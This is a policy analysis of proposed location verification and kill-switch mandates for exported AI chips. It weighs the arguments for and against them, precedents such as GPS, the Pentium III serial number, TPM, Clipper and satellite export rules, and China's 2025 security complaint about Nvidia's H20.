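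CSIS's other two analogies are the Clipper chip, a 1990s plan to give the US government keys to encrypted devices, and China's 2025 complaint about alleged backdoors in Nvidia's H20 chip, which Nvidia denied. The H20 case is directly relevant because it involves China and an AI chip. However, China complained when no American law required tracking, so the case provides little evidence of how much a mandate would add to China's objections.

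Some of the article's technical objections are out of date. It criticises a six-month deadline that later versions of the bill extended to a year, and it raises the problem of data centres with no internet connection, which could now use on-site audits. It also argues that a state like China could fool the timing checks. If so, smuggled chips would keep arriving and the checks would create little scarcity, so any push towards self-sufficiency would have to come from fear or politics.

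Cost is a weak objection, based on CSIS's figures. CSIS estimates that the firmware update would cost under $1 million and a worldwide network of 100 to 500 servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, while designing a single leading-edge AI chip costs more than $500 million. CSIS acknowledges that chip companies worry less about engineering costs than about how countries that care about sovereignty would view the feature.

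### The chip industry and customer trust

In public, the industry has objected mostly on engineering grounds. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet, another trade body, wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July 2025 to object to "burdensome" tracking requirements. They wanted a review of technical feasibility before any legislation. The association's members would have to pay for the checks and could lose sales because of them. Its later doubts about feasibility are also hard to reconcile with what Nvidia reportedly told Representative Foster in private. These objections include no forecast of what other countries would build.

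In Transformer's paraphrase, Nvidia sees backdoors and tracking as the same problem, because either could reduce overseas customers' trust and, in time, its market share. Transformer also describes a stronger version of the argument, in which a mandate sets off an international exodus from American technology and makes Huawei the more viable choice. It cites no lost orders or customer surveys to support this prediction, and it says Chinese suppliers remain far behind in quality and scale.

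Nvidia is better placed than anyone to know what its customers say about tracking, but it also has the most to lose from rules on chip sales. According to Faisal, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, at a hearing on 3 December 2026 that the company had spent $5 million lobbying against one of Banks's earlier export bills. Nvidia's record on smuggling is another reason to treat its warning about trust with caution, because its earlier denial also suited its commercial interest. In May 2025 Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that he said at the December hearing that he now believes computers with Nvidia chips are being smuggled.

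Nvidia's recent behaviour also fits poorly with that warning, because a company that expected location checks to drive its customers away would hesitate to impose them. Nvidia will require foreign neoclouds to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which lets customers verify the identity and location of their processors and already covers more than 100,000 processors.

There are two reasons not to give this much weight. First, Nvidia announced the requirement three days before the hearing, amid questions about whether the Singapore-based company Megaspeed had diverted Nvidia chips to China. Second, Huang (2026) presented Fleet Intelligence as a tool against smuggling in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, and did not repeat the warning about customer trust, but the hearing was a poor occasion to repeat it.

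Customers also have little choice at the moment. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, relays a report that Nvidia wants to see neoclouds' customer lists before allocating chips, and can take chips back if a data centre runs late. Demand still exceeds supply, so neoclouds may accept terms they would refuse if another supplier had good chips to spare. Fleet Intelligence is also milder than a check run by an American agency. Even so, it may become the first real test of the trust argument, since foreign neoclouds that dislike the software can start ordering elsewhere. After less than two weeks, it is too early to measure any effect.

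### The supporters' case

The Center for AI Safety's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* argues that broad export restrictions hinder smugglers but increase demand for Chinese chips, while approving more exports means many of the chips end up in China. Location verification is supposed to resolve this dilemma by letting American companies sell more abroad while officials concentrate on suspicious cases. The Center works on large-scale risks from AI and wants to keep advanced chips out of China, so it has a reason to present verification as good for American business too.

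Its page has more data than the opponents offer, but the data mostly support the saturation argument, that China could not quickly make many more chips whatever Washington did. They do not show that buyers would choose American chips because of verification. According to the page, Huawei can produce only 200,000 AI chips a year, while annual Chinese demand for Nvidia's H20 alone was an estimated 1.8 million, and China relies on the West for more than 90 per cent of its AI computing capacity. The page is undated and the figures look old. Transformer reported Chinese efforts to triple AI chip production within a year, but three times Huawei's figure would still have covered only a third of the estimated H20 demand.

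The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, makes a similar case in *The Chip Security Act: A Bipartisan Solution to Chip Smuggling* (2025). It calls the act essential to the "aggressive diffusion" of American AI technology around the world, because exporters would be confident that chips were reaching their intended buyers. It cites no evidence on how foreign buyers would react. It also asks whether Nvidia resists tracking because the company is "afraid of what we'll find".

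The Foundation argues that a standard firmware update should in principle make it possible to track Nvidia chips already sold abroad, and calls this good news. This also helps the Foundation's opponents. A foreign government may disagree that it is good news, because if Nvidia can add a location check to a chip years after selling it, buying before a mandate takes effect offers no protection.

Companies that sell location technology would gain most directly from a mandate because it would create their market. CSIS wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's standards body, to review the methods first, partly to separate credible technology from startups' unproven claims. According to the Foundation, a small team of generalist engineers built a prototype for the H100 in a few weeks. Vendors' claims and technical demonstrations can help establish whether the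 checks would work, but not how officials in Riyadh or Beijing would respond to them.

### Selling verified chips where Washington restricts unverified ones

Supporters' best answer to the worry about self-sufficiency is that on-chip controls could replace export bans. A blanket restriction has to cover every country that smugglers might use, so it also affects many honest buyers. Those buyers look for other suppliers, and foreign manufacturers start "designing out" American components so that US export rules no longer apply to their products. If Washington could check where chips went, it could allow sales to honest buyers, and manufacturers would have less reason to design out American technology.

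In *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Tao Burga, who works on export controls and AI security at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, sets out a detailed scheme for tying export limits to chip security features. The January 2025 rule on worldwide chip sales included an exception that let each company in a partly restricted country import the equivalent of 1,700 H100s a year, worth about $42.5 million, without a licence. Smugglers can set up a shell company in days for a few thousand dollars, so Burga expected the exception to become the weakest part of the controls. He proposes lowering the cap in places with a higher risk of diversion, including Malaysia, Singapore and India, unless the chips have security features certified by the Commerce Department.

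| Yearly cap per company, in H100 equivalents | January 2025 rule | Burga's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Chips without certified security features | 1,700 | 200 |
| Chips with certified security features | 1,700 | 1,700 |

To earn certification, a manufacturer would have to show either that it and the Commerce Department could regularly verify that the chips had not moved to a forbidden destination, or that chips moved there would slow down sharply, for example because someone revoked an operating licence. The features would also have to resist tampering. A manufacturer could choose the location check alone, which creates no risk that the chips will be disabled. Throttling does create that risk, so the trade would reduce a buyer's overall risk only if the risk of a ban fell by enough to compensate.

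Compared with the January 2025 rule, the scheme does not relieve a buyer in Malaysia. If the buyer accepts verification, it can import as many chips as before. If it refuses, it loses 1,500 of the 1,700 chips it could import. Burga acknowledges that the plan is an expansion of export controls, though he notes that other versions could lower restrictions overall. The scheme relieves pressure only if Washington would otherwise have cut the cap for everyone. It also depends on the January 2025 rule, which is gone. RAND had earlier proposed a version that would benefit buyers more clearly by exempting chips with such mechanisms from the export controls.

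Burga offers precedents but no data on how buyers behave. In 2016 the Commerce Department exempted sensitive data from some export restrictions if companies encrypted it well enough, and the large American cloud providers now advertise that they meet the standard. This is decent evidence that suppliers will redesign their products to get easier export terms, but poor evidence of how customers would react to location checks. Strong encryption protects a customer's data from outsiders, whereas a location check gives an outsider information about the customer.

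CSIS opposes the mandate but recommends something similar. It would let trusted foreign companies volunteer for verification in return for streamlined access to American technology. CSIS and Burga agree that verification can be part of a bargain, but differ over whether Washington should impose it on buyers who get nothing in exchange.

### The test in China

Burga rules out selling China secured versions of restricted chips, arguing that a determined state could defeat the mechanisms. Aarne and Petrie (2025) do envisage agreements between rival states, based on hardware both sides could trust. But this would require joint design or duplicate security processors, and no bill before Congress includes either.

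Congress has instead moved to put the tracking requirement and the Blackwell ban into the same defence package. Faisal quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren, who backs all three chip bills, summing them up as a plan to keep chips and chipmaking machines from China while "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". China would therefore face tracking on top of a ban. When Beijing denounced the package in July, it was objecting to bans and tracking together, so its reaction is weak evidence of how it views tracking alone.

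Location checks are poorly suited to lawful sales in China, so the replacement argument probably doesn't extend to licensed H200 sales there. The Foundation for American Innovation puts the checks' median accuracy at about 60 miles, which is enough to distinguish China from Malaysia but not a commercial data centre from a military one in the same city. If officials object to who in China uses the chips, confirming that the chips are in China gives them no reason to approve more sales. They would learn more from on-site audits or usage reports, but Beijing would find those harder to accept.

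Changes in US policy are a further problem for any deal in which Chinese companies accept tracking in return for steady chip supplies. In 2025 Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that location verification makes sense only while the US government cares about restricting China's access to chips, and that this concern "may not exist for much longer". He seemed right in December 2025, when President Trump moved to allow H200 sales to China, but a year later Congress was writing a new ban. A Chinese company that had accepted such a deal would have had little protection from these changes.

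### Third countries under licence requirements

Location checks could still plausibly replace American licence requirements for countries that face them, or may soon face them, mainly because Washington fears that their chips will move on to China. Several Gulf states fit this description, and Malaysia and Singapore come close. A location check addresses that fear directly. Allies that can already buy chips freely would gain no relief from verification, so for them it is an added burden, though probably a light one.

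The best precedent is a Commerce Department programme for approved foreign data centres, which required applicants to be able to verify that their chips had stayed in the country. Burga considers it the most concrete case of a conditional export control. But the programme came with the same short-lived January 2025 rule, so there is almost no record of buyers accepting the condition and getting more chips in return. The Chip Security Act calls only for recommendations from Commerce on flexibility and doesn't guarantee any buyer a licence.

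Location checks can't remove the need for one newer licence. Since 19 November 2026, Faisal reports, overseas data centres have needed a US licence to supply more than 12 million points of processing performance, or about 750 H100s on the conversion Burga uses, to companies with headquarters in China. The rule applies according to who rents the computing power, and a chip in a Malaysian data centre can pass every location check while a Chinese company trains a model on it. Nvidia's demand for customer lists comes closer to providing the information Washington wants, but it is also more intrusive.

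The two policies are already arriving together in Southeast Asia. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, points out that Nvidia's resellers in Malaysia and Singapore face both the tracking software and the new rules on remote access. If companies there prove that their chips have not been moved and Washington responds by making licences easier to get, the replacement argument will have its first real support. If licences get no easier, those companies will be in the position CSIS warned about.

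Even if on-chip controls drove foreign customers away from Nvidia, the near-term effect on China's self-sufficiency would probably be small. Huawei would be an obvious alternative for a Malaysian company that stopped buying from Nvidia. But if Huawei can't meet demand at home, it has few chips to sell abroad, and any it did export would leave fewer for Chinese buyers. The loss of these customers would matter more later, once Chinese factories had spare capacity and foreign sales could help pay for the next generation of chips.

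## Earlier cases of US control over exported technology

Much of the argument over on-chip controls rests on precedent. The United States has exported technology with built-in controls before, and foreign governments have sometimes built replacements. Four of the five cases below involve a built-in control or the fear of one. The fifth, the rules on satellite exports, was in practice a ban for China, and it helps show how a ban differs from a built-in control.

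| Case | Control | Used or only feared | What others built | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | US could degrade or deny the civilian signal | Degraded until 2000; denial feared | China's BeiDou and Europe's Galileo | 26 years from approval (BeiDou); 17 from proposal to first services (Galileo) |
| Trusted Platform Module | Foreign-designed chip that vouches for a computer's software | Only feared | A Chinese standard and chips | About 4 years |
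| Pentium III serial number | Number that identifies each processor | Only feared | Chinese processors, but no full replacement for Intel | Unfinished after 25 years |
| Clipper Chip | Decryption keys held by US agencies | Mostly feared, since few people used it | No state rival | None |
| Satellite export rules | Licences for satellites and parts | Used | European satellites sold as free of controlled US parts | About 8 years |

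### GPS, BeiDou and Galileo

GPS is the closest precedent for remote disablement. If Washington denied the signal, receivers that people had already bought would stop being useful, as a disabled chip would. The US military runs the satellites, and until 2000 it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, a practice called selective availability that could put readings in the 1990s off by as much as 100 metres. But American civilians received the same degraded signal as everyone else, and foreign governments worried more about losing GPS altogether in a crisis.

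A popular account traces BeiDou, China's alternative to GPS, to a confrontation over Taiwan in March 1996. Goward (2023) writes in *PNT, Sovereignty, & BeiDou Genesis* that China fired three missiles, lost two of them, and blamed American interference with GPS. The humiliation, in Goward's words, "birthed a 24-year effort" to build BeiDou. The story seems to come from one retired senior officer, whom Chan does not name in *'Unforgettable humiliation' led to development of GPS equivalent*. The South China Morning Post later repeated it, also citing unnamed military sources.

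China had already started BeiDou when this incident happened. Chinese scientists proposed a two-satellite positioning system in 1983 and tested the idea with satellites in orbit in 1989. The government approved the programme in February 1994, two years before the missile tests, according to *Navigation system's historical timeline* (Zhao, 2020), published by the state-run China Daily. A workshop paper, *Development of the BeiDou Navigation Satellite System*, gives the same year.

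The incident is also doubtful. Poole (1996), in *Chinese missiles land 30 miles from Taiwan*, reported that Taiwan's Defence Ministry said the first two missiles had fallen inside their target areas. Tsai and Li's *Chinese Exercise*, which includes assessments by US naval intelligence, lists three missiles on 8 March, two aimed near the port of Kaohsiung and one near Keelung, and a fourth on 13 March. It mentions no lost missiles. The retired officer, however, described three shots near Keelung. The Christian Science Monitor's *China's Missile 'Tests' Reveal A Potential US Can't Ignore* described Taiwanese officials as unnerved by the missiles' accuracy, which some Western analysts still doubted.

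None of this disproves a tracking failure. The officer said "we lost track" of the second and third missiles, which could have happened even if they landed where China intended. A scare in 1996 may also have persuaded the army to support a larger, global version of BeiDou, but the only evidence is what unnamed officers said years later. The better-documented motive, which Zhao gives for the 1994 decision, was to ease China's "heavy reliance on foreign networks". China therefore started building a rival to GPS because it feared dependence, before any alleged cut-off.

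In its 1999 proposal, *Galileo*, the European Commission warned that relying on foreign systems for safety-critical navigation raised "serious problems of both sovereignty and security". It also worried that a near-monopoly could one day charge high fees, and that European companies would lose out in a market it expected to reach €40 billion by 2005. GPS worked poorly in cities and in the far north. The Commission had explored a joint system, but the United States would not share control of GPS. The Commission estimated that Galileo would cost €2.2–2.9 billion to build and €140–205 million a year to run.

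American officials found it hard to believe that Europe wanted Galileo for security reasons. *Galileo and GPS* (Lewis, 2004) puts the likelihood of a GPS shut-off over Europe at "nil" and says many Americans suspected a commercial motive, or a wish for some control over US military activity. Lewis's own explanation is that the motive was political, because European leaders wanted independence in space. The French president, Jacques Chirac, said that Europe would become an American "vassal" without Galileo. A government can evidently spend billions to protect itself against a shut-off that the supplier considers impossible.

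The end of selective availability is a rough test of how much the control itself mattered. President Clinton had promised in 1996 to stop degrading the civilian GPS signal by 2006, but his administration stopped in May 2000, partly, according to Lewis, because it feared the practice gave other countries an incentive to build their own systems. European governments went ahead with Galileo anyway. In December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the US deputy defence secretary, wrote to his European counterparts to warn that Galileo's signals could interfere with the American military signal. By 2003 Washington had accepted that it could not stop the project. Galileo's first services began in December 2016, years later than planned.

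Galileo therefore did not depend on the one control Washington was regularly using. The test is weaker evidence on the fear of a complete cut-off, because Washington kept the power to deny GPS. The US government's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the change said the military was developing ways to deny the signal regionally instead of degrading it worldwide.

The US promise not to degrade the GPS signal again was at first only a statement of intent. In September 2007 the government decided to buy a new generation of satellites without the feature that degraded it. Its page on *Selective Availability* says this would make the policy permanent. Foreign buyers of AI chips could similarly distinguish between a law that doesn't require a kill switch and a chip that cannot contain one. Yet Lewis doubts that even a share in running GPS would have satisfied Europe's wish for independence.

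By 2004 China had also bought into Galileo, the European system, as one of its foreign partners, and press reports said it was interested in the encrypted service meant for security agencies. Lewis points out that China had used earlier partnerships to learn and to speed up its own space programme. Access to a second foreign supplier therefore did not end China's wish for a domestic system, and may have helped China build one. China launched the last satellite of the global BeiDou system in June 2020.

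### The Pentium III serial number

Intel released the Pentium III in February 1999 with a unique number in every chip, which any program on the computer could read. Intel said companies could use the number to keep track of their machines and make internet transactions more secure. The number could not disable the chip, and it left the computer only if software sent it. Of the five cases, this one most resembles location verification.

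China's Ministry of Information Industry soon warned government agencies about the "hidden perils" of the chip. The Register's *China says no to Pentium III, chip IDs and Win98* (1999) reported that the ministry wanted domestic computer makers to turn the number off. *The Wolf Has Come* (Cao, 1999), published in the army newspaper PLA Daily in August, reported that government offices and critical industries such as banking and telecommunications had to disable the number when they bought a Pentium III computer. Even then, they could use the computer only on its own or on an internal network.

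In its announcement about the serial number, the ministry also criticised Windows 98 and foreign servers, and said it would ban imports of routers and firewalls where Chinese alternatives existed. It relayed statements from 13 Chinese computer makers, who said the American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade two months earlier had taught them more about US "hegemonic ambitions", and that the safest course was "to use our own products". The move to restrict products that lacked the control suggests that officials were using the serial number to argue for a policy they already wanted.

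Cao's article also mentions speculation about a war in which "by turning off a computer you turn off an enemy country". The serial number only identified a chip and gave nobody that power. Since the article discussed even this number alongside shutting down a country's computers, Chinese officials may not accept assurances that an American location check does nothing else.

As an immediate remedy, manufacturers could simply turn off the serial number. IBM and Dell shipped Pentium III computers with it off, according to The Independent's *Network*, and an Intel spokesman told Tech Monitor that as far as he knew the company could still sell to the Chinese government if the number was disabled. Privacy groups in the United States had also objected, and Intel left the number out of its next main processor, the Pentium 4.

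The Chinese Academy of Sciences began work on a processor, Loongson, in 2001. But the ministry had already given a sufficient reason to build one in 1999, when it said that China had no processor or operating system of its own and needed to speed up its efforts. The serial number probably made that case a little easier to argue, though there is no sign that it changed what China built. The effort did not quickly replace Intel, either. Fortune (2024) relayed a Financial Times report that guidelines released in December 2023 were intended to move Chinese government departments off Intel chips and Windows.

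### The Trusted Platform Module and China's standard

The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small security chip in most modern computers. It stores encryption keys and records a digital fingerprint of each program the computer loads as it starts up. It can sign this record so that someone elsewhere can check that nobody has altered the software. The Trusted Computing Group, a consortium whose founders include Intel, Microsoft and IBM, has published the TPM standard since 2003. The chip contains no switch that the US government controls. Critics feared that companies would use the chip to refuse service to computers running software they disliked, and officials in China were uneasy about relying on foreign encryption for their computers' basic security.

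China published its own specification, the Trusted Cryptography Module, in December 2007, about four years after the consortium was founded. The module does much the same job using Chinese encryption methods. One of its leading advocates is the engineer Shen Changxiang. In 1999, in connection with the Pentium III affair, Cao quoted him urging China to develop its own computer technology.

Fear of foreign control was only one motive, and it is hard to separate from Beijing's wish to control encryption. Chinese rules from 1999 already required government approval for encryption products, so foreign manufacturers could not sell TPMs freely in China regardless of what the chips did. A national standard also helps domestic companies. Lewis describes WAPI, a wireless security standard from the same period, as a way for China to gain commercial advantage. He says China kept the encryption mechanism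 secret and tried to make foreign companies work with Chinese partners.

The two standards later moved closer together. The second version of the TPM, released in 2014, lets manufacturers use Chinese encryption methods, and Chinese companies now make chips to that standard. China therefore got part of what it wanted by building an alternative and part through changes to the original. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival states could design chip security together or supply their own security processors. These options would give a suspicious buyer a similar choice.

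### The Clipper Chip and foreign sales

Opponents of the Chip Security Act often cite the Clipper Chip, which the Clinton administration announced in 1993. The National Security Agency developed it to encrypt telephone calls while letting the government listen in. According to Crypto Museum, two federal agencies would jointly hold each chip's key. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* describes how they would release it on a court order. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, has used Clipper as a warning against building government access into chips, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*.

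Hardly anyone bought the Clipper chip. Crypto Museum knows of only one product that used it, an AT&T telephone device. The device cost more than $1,000, the US government was its only major customer, and most of the units the government bought sat unopened in storage for over a decade, according to *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*. Blaze recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that critics asked why industry should adopt expensive hardware when ordinary computers were becoming able to encrypt data with software. A 1994 research paper also showed that users could get around the part of the system that gave the government access by trying about 65,000 possibilities, because only a 16-bit code protected it. The project ended in 1996.

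CSIS says the Clipper episode brought American technology companies "reputational damage and commercial losses" while European and Asian firms offered alternatives, but it gives no figures and names no lost contract. Few companies offered the device to foreign customers, so its rejection abroad could hardly have cost American companies much. The claim about lost sales therefore does not hold up, although the episode may well have made some buyers more suspicious of American products.

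American companies complained about losing foreign business at the time, but they usually blamed the licensing rules on exports of strong encryption, which were a separate policy from Clipper. Walker (1994), testifying to Congress for the security industry, listed Clipper and the export rules as different grievances. He pointed to "clear evidence" that similar products were available abroad, and said that foreign governments had not imposed matching controls. If American companies lost sales because the export rules led foreign buyers to get encryption elsewhere, those losses are evidence about export restrictions rather than about Clipper.

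The US government later connected the two policies. From the end of 1996, it let companies export somewhat stronger encryption if they promised to build products from which the authorities could recover keys. Some supporters of chip controls now propose the same kind of bargain. The government dropped the condition for that class of encryption in 1998 and relaxed most of the remaining limits in 2000.

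CAIS Action Fund rejects the comparison between chip tracking and the Clipper chip, with good reason. Clipper was meant to let the government read people's communications, while a location check reveals only roughly where a chip is. Clipper also needed new hardware and relied on secret algorithms. But not every difference makes tracking easier for foreign buyers to accept. The Clinton administration asked companies to adopt Clipper voluntarily, and people who disliked it could encrypt their calls and messages some other way, whereas an AI company cannot replace an Nvidia accelerator with free software.

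### Satellites without American parts

The satellite rules worked through licensing rather than a function inside the product. Congress acted after an outcry over two American manufacturers, Loral and Hughes, that had helped Chinese engineers investigate failed rocket launches. From March 1999, the State Department licensed commercial communications satellites and their parts under the same rules as weapons. The rules still applied when a controlled part was built into a foreign product, so a French manufacturer needed American permission to launch a satellite containing such a part on a Chinese rocket. In practice, Washington stopped granting that permission.

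Alcatel Space, a French company that later became part of Thales Alenia Space, responded by designing satellites that it sold as free of controlled American parts. A Chinese rocket launched one of them, Chinasat 6B, in July 2007. The motive is much clearer than in the GPS case, because leaving out American parts had little engineering benefit but let customers use cheap Chinese rockets. The ban clearly caused this redesign, even though Europe already had a satellite industry and governments keen to support it.

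In 2013 Aeroflex, an American supplier, agreed to pay $8 million to settle charges that it had exported controlled parts without the right licences. Thales Alenia had used American parts of this kind in the redesigned satellites it marketed as unrestricted, and it gave up the product line. After 14 years of trying, Thales Alenia, a leading European manufacturer, still could not do without American suppliers entirely.

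China was the main target of these rules, but buying a French satellite changed its supplier without making it more self-sufficient. China was also developing a larger communications satellite of its own, and launched one for Nigeria in 2007. The American rules gave it another reason to do this work, but it had been building communications satellites since the 1980s. Claims that the rules destroyed the American share of the world market are hard to confirm, because operators order only a couple of dozen large communications satellites in a typical year, so a few contracts can change the shares considerably. Demand also fell after the telecoms crash of 2000.

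US officials had argued about this risk before the rules changed. Lewis describes a debate in the 1990s in which some believed tight controls would only encourage foreign satellite programmes, while others feared looser ones would leak technology. He concludes that trying to prevent foreign programmes "does not work", because Washington underestimated foreign governments, which were committed to their programmes and could get the technology elsewhere. His argument is persuasive for satellites but applies less well to advanced chips, because the United States and its allies still control much of the equipment needed to make them.

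### Embedded controls compared with the ban

Customers could not use a Chinese launch for a satellite that contained an American part. The embedded controls left users more choice. Chinese agencies could keep buying Pentium IIIs with the serial number turned off, and users could ignore Clipper. Europe and China continued to use GPS while they built their own systems. Buyers therefore seem less likely to replace a technology immediately because of an embedded control than because of a ban, provided that they can turn the control off or tolerate it.

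Manufacturers solved China's problem with the Pentium III by disabling the feature, but the Chip Security Act would rule out that option by requiring them to keep some form of verification. If the Commerce Department allowed it, a buyer could still disconnect its chips from the internet and offer audits instead. This might be enough for a ministry that only wants to keep its computers from contacting an American server, but it would not satisfy one that also objects to American inspectors.

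The type of control also seems to matter. The US power to deny GPS led governments to spend decades on alternatives, whereas the Pentium III's serial number led to warnings, restrictions and calls for Chinese products. This fits Farrell and Newman's evidence that states tolerate surveillance for longer than the threat of a cut-off. The two cases are hard to compare, however, because in 1999 China could build satellites but had no processor of its own. Its milder response to the Pentium III may partly have reflected a lack of alternatives.

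### Countries that did not build a rival

Lists of famous rivals to American technology, such as BeiDou and Galileo, make building a rival look like the normal response to a control, because they leave out governments that complained and then did nothing. Most countries still depend on someone else for satellite navigation. Goward counts 195 countries, of which only three have global systems of their own, along with the European Union. If the EU's 27 members are counted as having one, about 165 countries do not.

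Many of these countries have the same reason to fear a cut-off as Europe did, but most could never have afforded a constellation of satellites, so their inaction is weak evidence about China. Powers that could afford one commonly built one. Russia, China and the EU have global systems, and India has a regional one that Goward expects it to extend. This record suggests that a feared control will rarely lead a small Gulf state to develop a domestic replacement. It also suggests that China is likely to develop a rival, but we can't tell from it how much of that effort comes from the control.

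The Pentium III is the best example of a feared control that did not lead another country to develop a rival. Chinese officials were worried enough to issue formal instructions, but they kept allowing purchases of Intel computers, and China later developed its own processors in pursuit of a much older goal. Clipper is a less useful example because customers could avoid it so easily that foreign governments had little reason to build anything in response.

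### Why chips are harder than satellites or standards

A government that wants its own security standard mostly has to write it and make companies use it. China's security module had to do a few specialised jobs well, not outperform the world's best processors, and factories could make it with older processes. A state can create a market for such a chip by having its own agencies buy it, even if no foreign customer wants it.

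Satellite navigation is much more expensive, but a country has to build only one constellation. The planned BeiDou system would have 30 to 35 satellites, according to Chan's article, and could serve any number of people at once. Each accelerator can do only so much computing, so a country that needs a million accelerators has to make a million, and then make more as they age. A working prototype or a small production run would leave most of the country's demand unmet.

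Users of satellite navigation also give up little when a rival system appears. A phone can combine signals from GPS and Galileo, and the US government recognised that the two together would be more reliable. By contrast, an AI company that moves from Nvidia to Huawei may have to rewrite software and accept slower chips. The Chinese government could therefore introduce BeiDou without asking anyone to stop using GPS, but it cannot replace Nvidia's chips with so little disruption to the companies that use them.

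The obstacles are greatest in manufacturing. A state that can pay for a satellite constellation can also pay to design a leading-edge AI chip. But TSMC made over 90 per cent of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023, according to CSIS. Matching TSMC takes years of production experience and specialised machines, many of which US export bans restrict. When Lewis wrote in 2004, by contrast, governments could acquire the ability to build navigation satellites without American help.

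These differences make BeiDou and Galileo poor guides to how quickly on-chip controls could raise China's chip production. Ordinary computer processors are a better comparison, and China's long effort to remove Intel chips from government offices suggests that progress would be slow even with strong official support. But China would start with a far larger chip industry than it had in 1999.

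## China's 2025 security complaint about Nvidia's H20

In July 2025, Chinese regulators cited American proposals for on-chip controls when they questioned the safety of Nvidia's H20. This is the closest thing to a direct test of the critics' prediction. But Congress had not enacted the controls, so the episode is better evidence of how Chinese officials use the prospect of controls than of how they would respond to real ones.

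### From the Chip Security Act to the summons

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Senate version of the Chip Security Act on 9 May 2025, six days before the House bill. It received little or no significant media attention at the time, according to Asia Times. The US government was blocking H20 sales that spring, so Chinese buyers had no new chips to worry about. On 14 July Nvidia announced that the Trump administration had promised to license the H20 again, and the Chinese warnings started about a week later.

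The first warning came from the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency, which posted it on WeChat on 21 July. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the ministry warned that foreign chips, devices and software might contain backdoors, which are hidden ways around a product's security. It said manufacturers could use them to switch on cameras and microphones or to collect data. The ministry suggested using domestic chips and operating systems for "key confidential positions", updating systems regularly and checking device logs. Its examples fit phones and laptops better than data-centre accelerators, and the translated passages mention neither Nvidia nor location verification.

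Two days later, the White House published its AI Action Plan, in which it told agencies to "explore leveraging new and existing location verification features" on advanced chips. The word "existing" implied that chips already on sale might be able to report where they were. The location checks were meant to find chips that had reached countries such as China illegally, but new H20s would be in China with Washington's permission. American officials would therefore learn nothing new from a check that merely placed an H20 there.

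On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain the H20's "vulnerabilities and backdoors" and hand over supporting documents. It said serious security problems in Nvidia's chips had come to light but described none. It added that US lawmakers wanted "tracking and location" features in exported chips, and that unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking and "remote shutdown" was "already mature". Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), the official English report, gives the same reasons. According to Geopolitechs, the reference to location verification is the main difference between this summons and earlier Chinese action against American chip companies.

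The summons was a mild step. Chinese law does not normally treat a summons as a penalty, and Geopolitechs puts the maximum fine for a company under the relevant provisions at 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000. At that point Nvidia faced only the threat of a formal cybersecurity review, which would have been more serious because a company that fails one can lose its sales to operators of critical infrastructure, mainly government agencies and state-owned enterprises.

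### Nvidia's denial and the Chinese commentaries

Nvidia replied the same day that its chips had no backdoors for remote access or control. The next day a commentator for People's Daily, the Communist Party's official newspaper, asked "Nvidia, how can I trust you?" and demanded "convincing security proofs", as Reuters' *China state media says Nvidia must provide 'security proofs' to regain trust* reported. David Bandurski of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, points out that the piece never ran in the printed paper. It appeared on a WeChat account, with a video, under the name of a young editor who called himself "your Party newspaper commentary guy". Bandurski reads it as an attempt to make Nvidia uncomfortable rather than a formal statement of the leadership's view, though many foreign outlets treated it as a statement from the newspaper.

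In *Mourning for GPT-4o Boyfriends + Beijing Hates the H20?*, Schneider and Zhang argue that the campaign was more coordinated. They reason that someone above any single ministry must have approved it, because the intelligence ministry, the internet regulator and a central media outlet all criticised the same chip. Both readings may be right, since leaders can approve a campaign and still choose informal channels that are easy to disown.

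Nvidia answered more fully on 5 August, in English and Chinese. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that Nvidia's processors "do not and should not" have kill switches or backdoors. The "should not" was meant for some policymakers in Washington who wanted to require them. Reber compared a hardwired kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. He defended optional monitoring software that customers control, so Nvidia could still offer location checks in that form later. On the same day, a senior US official confirmed that the US government was discussing "software or physical changes" to improve location tracking, according to Bloomberg's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025).

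A week later Reuters reported that US officials had hidden tracking devices in some shipments of high-end chips to catch smugglers. The trackers were separate from the chips, and the report came too late to have prompted the summons, but it made American assurances harder to believe.

### American research in the Chinese case against the H20

On 10 August, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, published *How the United States Installs 'Backdoors' in Chips* (2025). The article describes how a manufacturer could make the H20's power circuits shut the chip down after 500 hours of use, or have its firmware prevent it from starting in the wrong location. An update to CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, could deliver the same kind of instruction. The article presents no evidence that an H20 contains any of this. It does make the shrewd point that a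 backdoor in the H20 would harm nobody outside China, because Nvidia sells the chip almost exclusively there. A control that Washington required in chips sold everywhere could affect buyers in other countries too, though officials could still apply it selectively.

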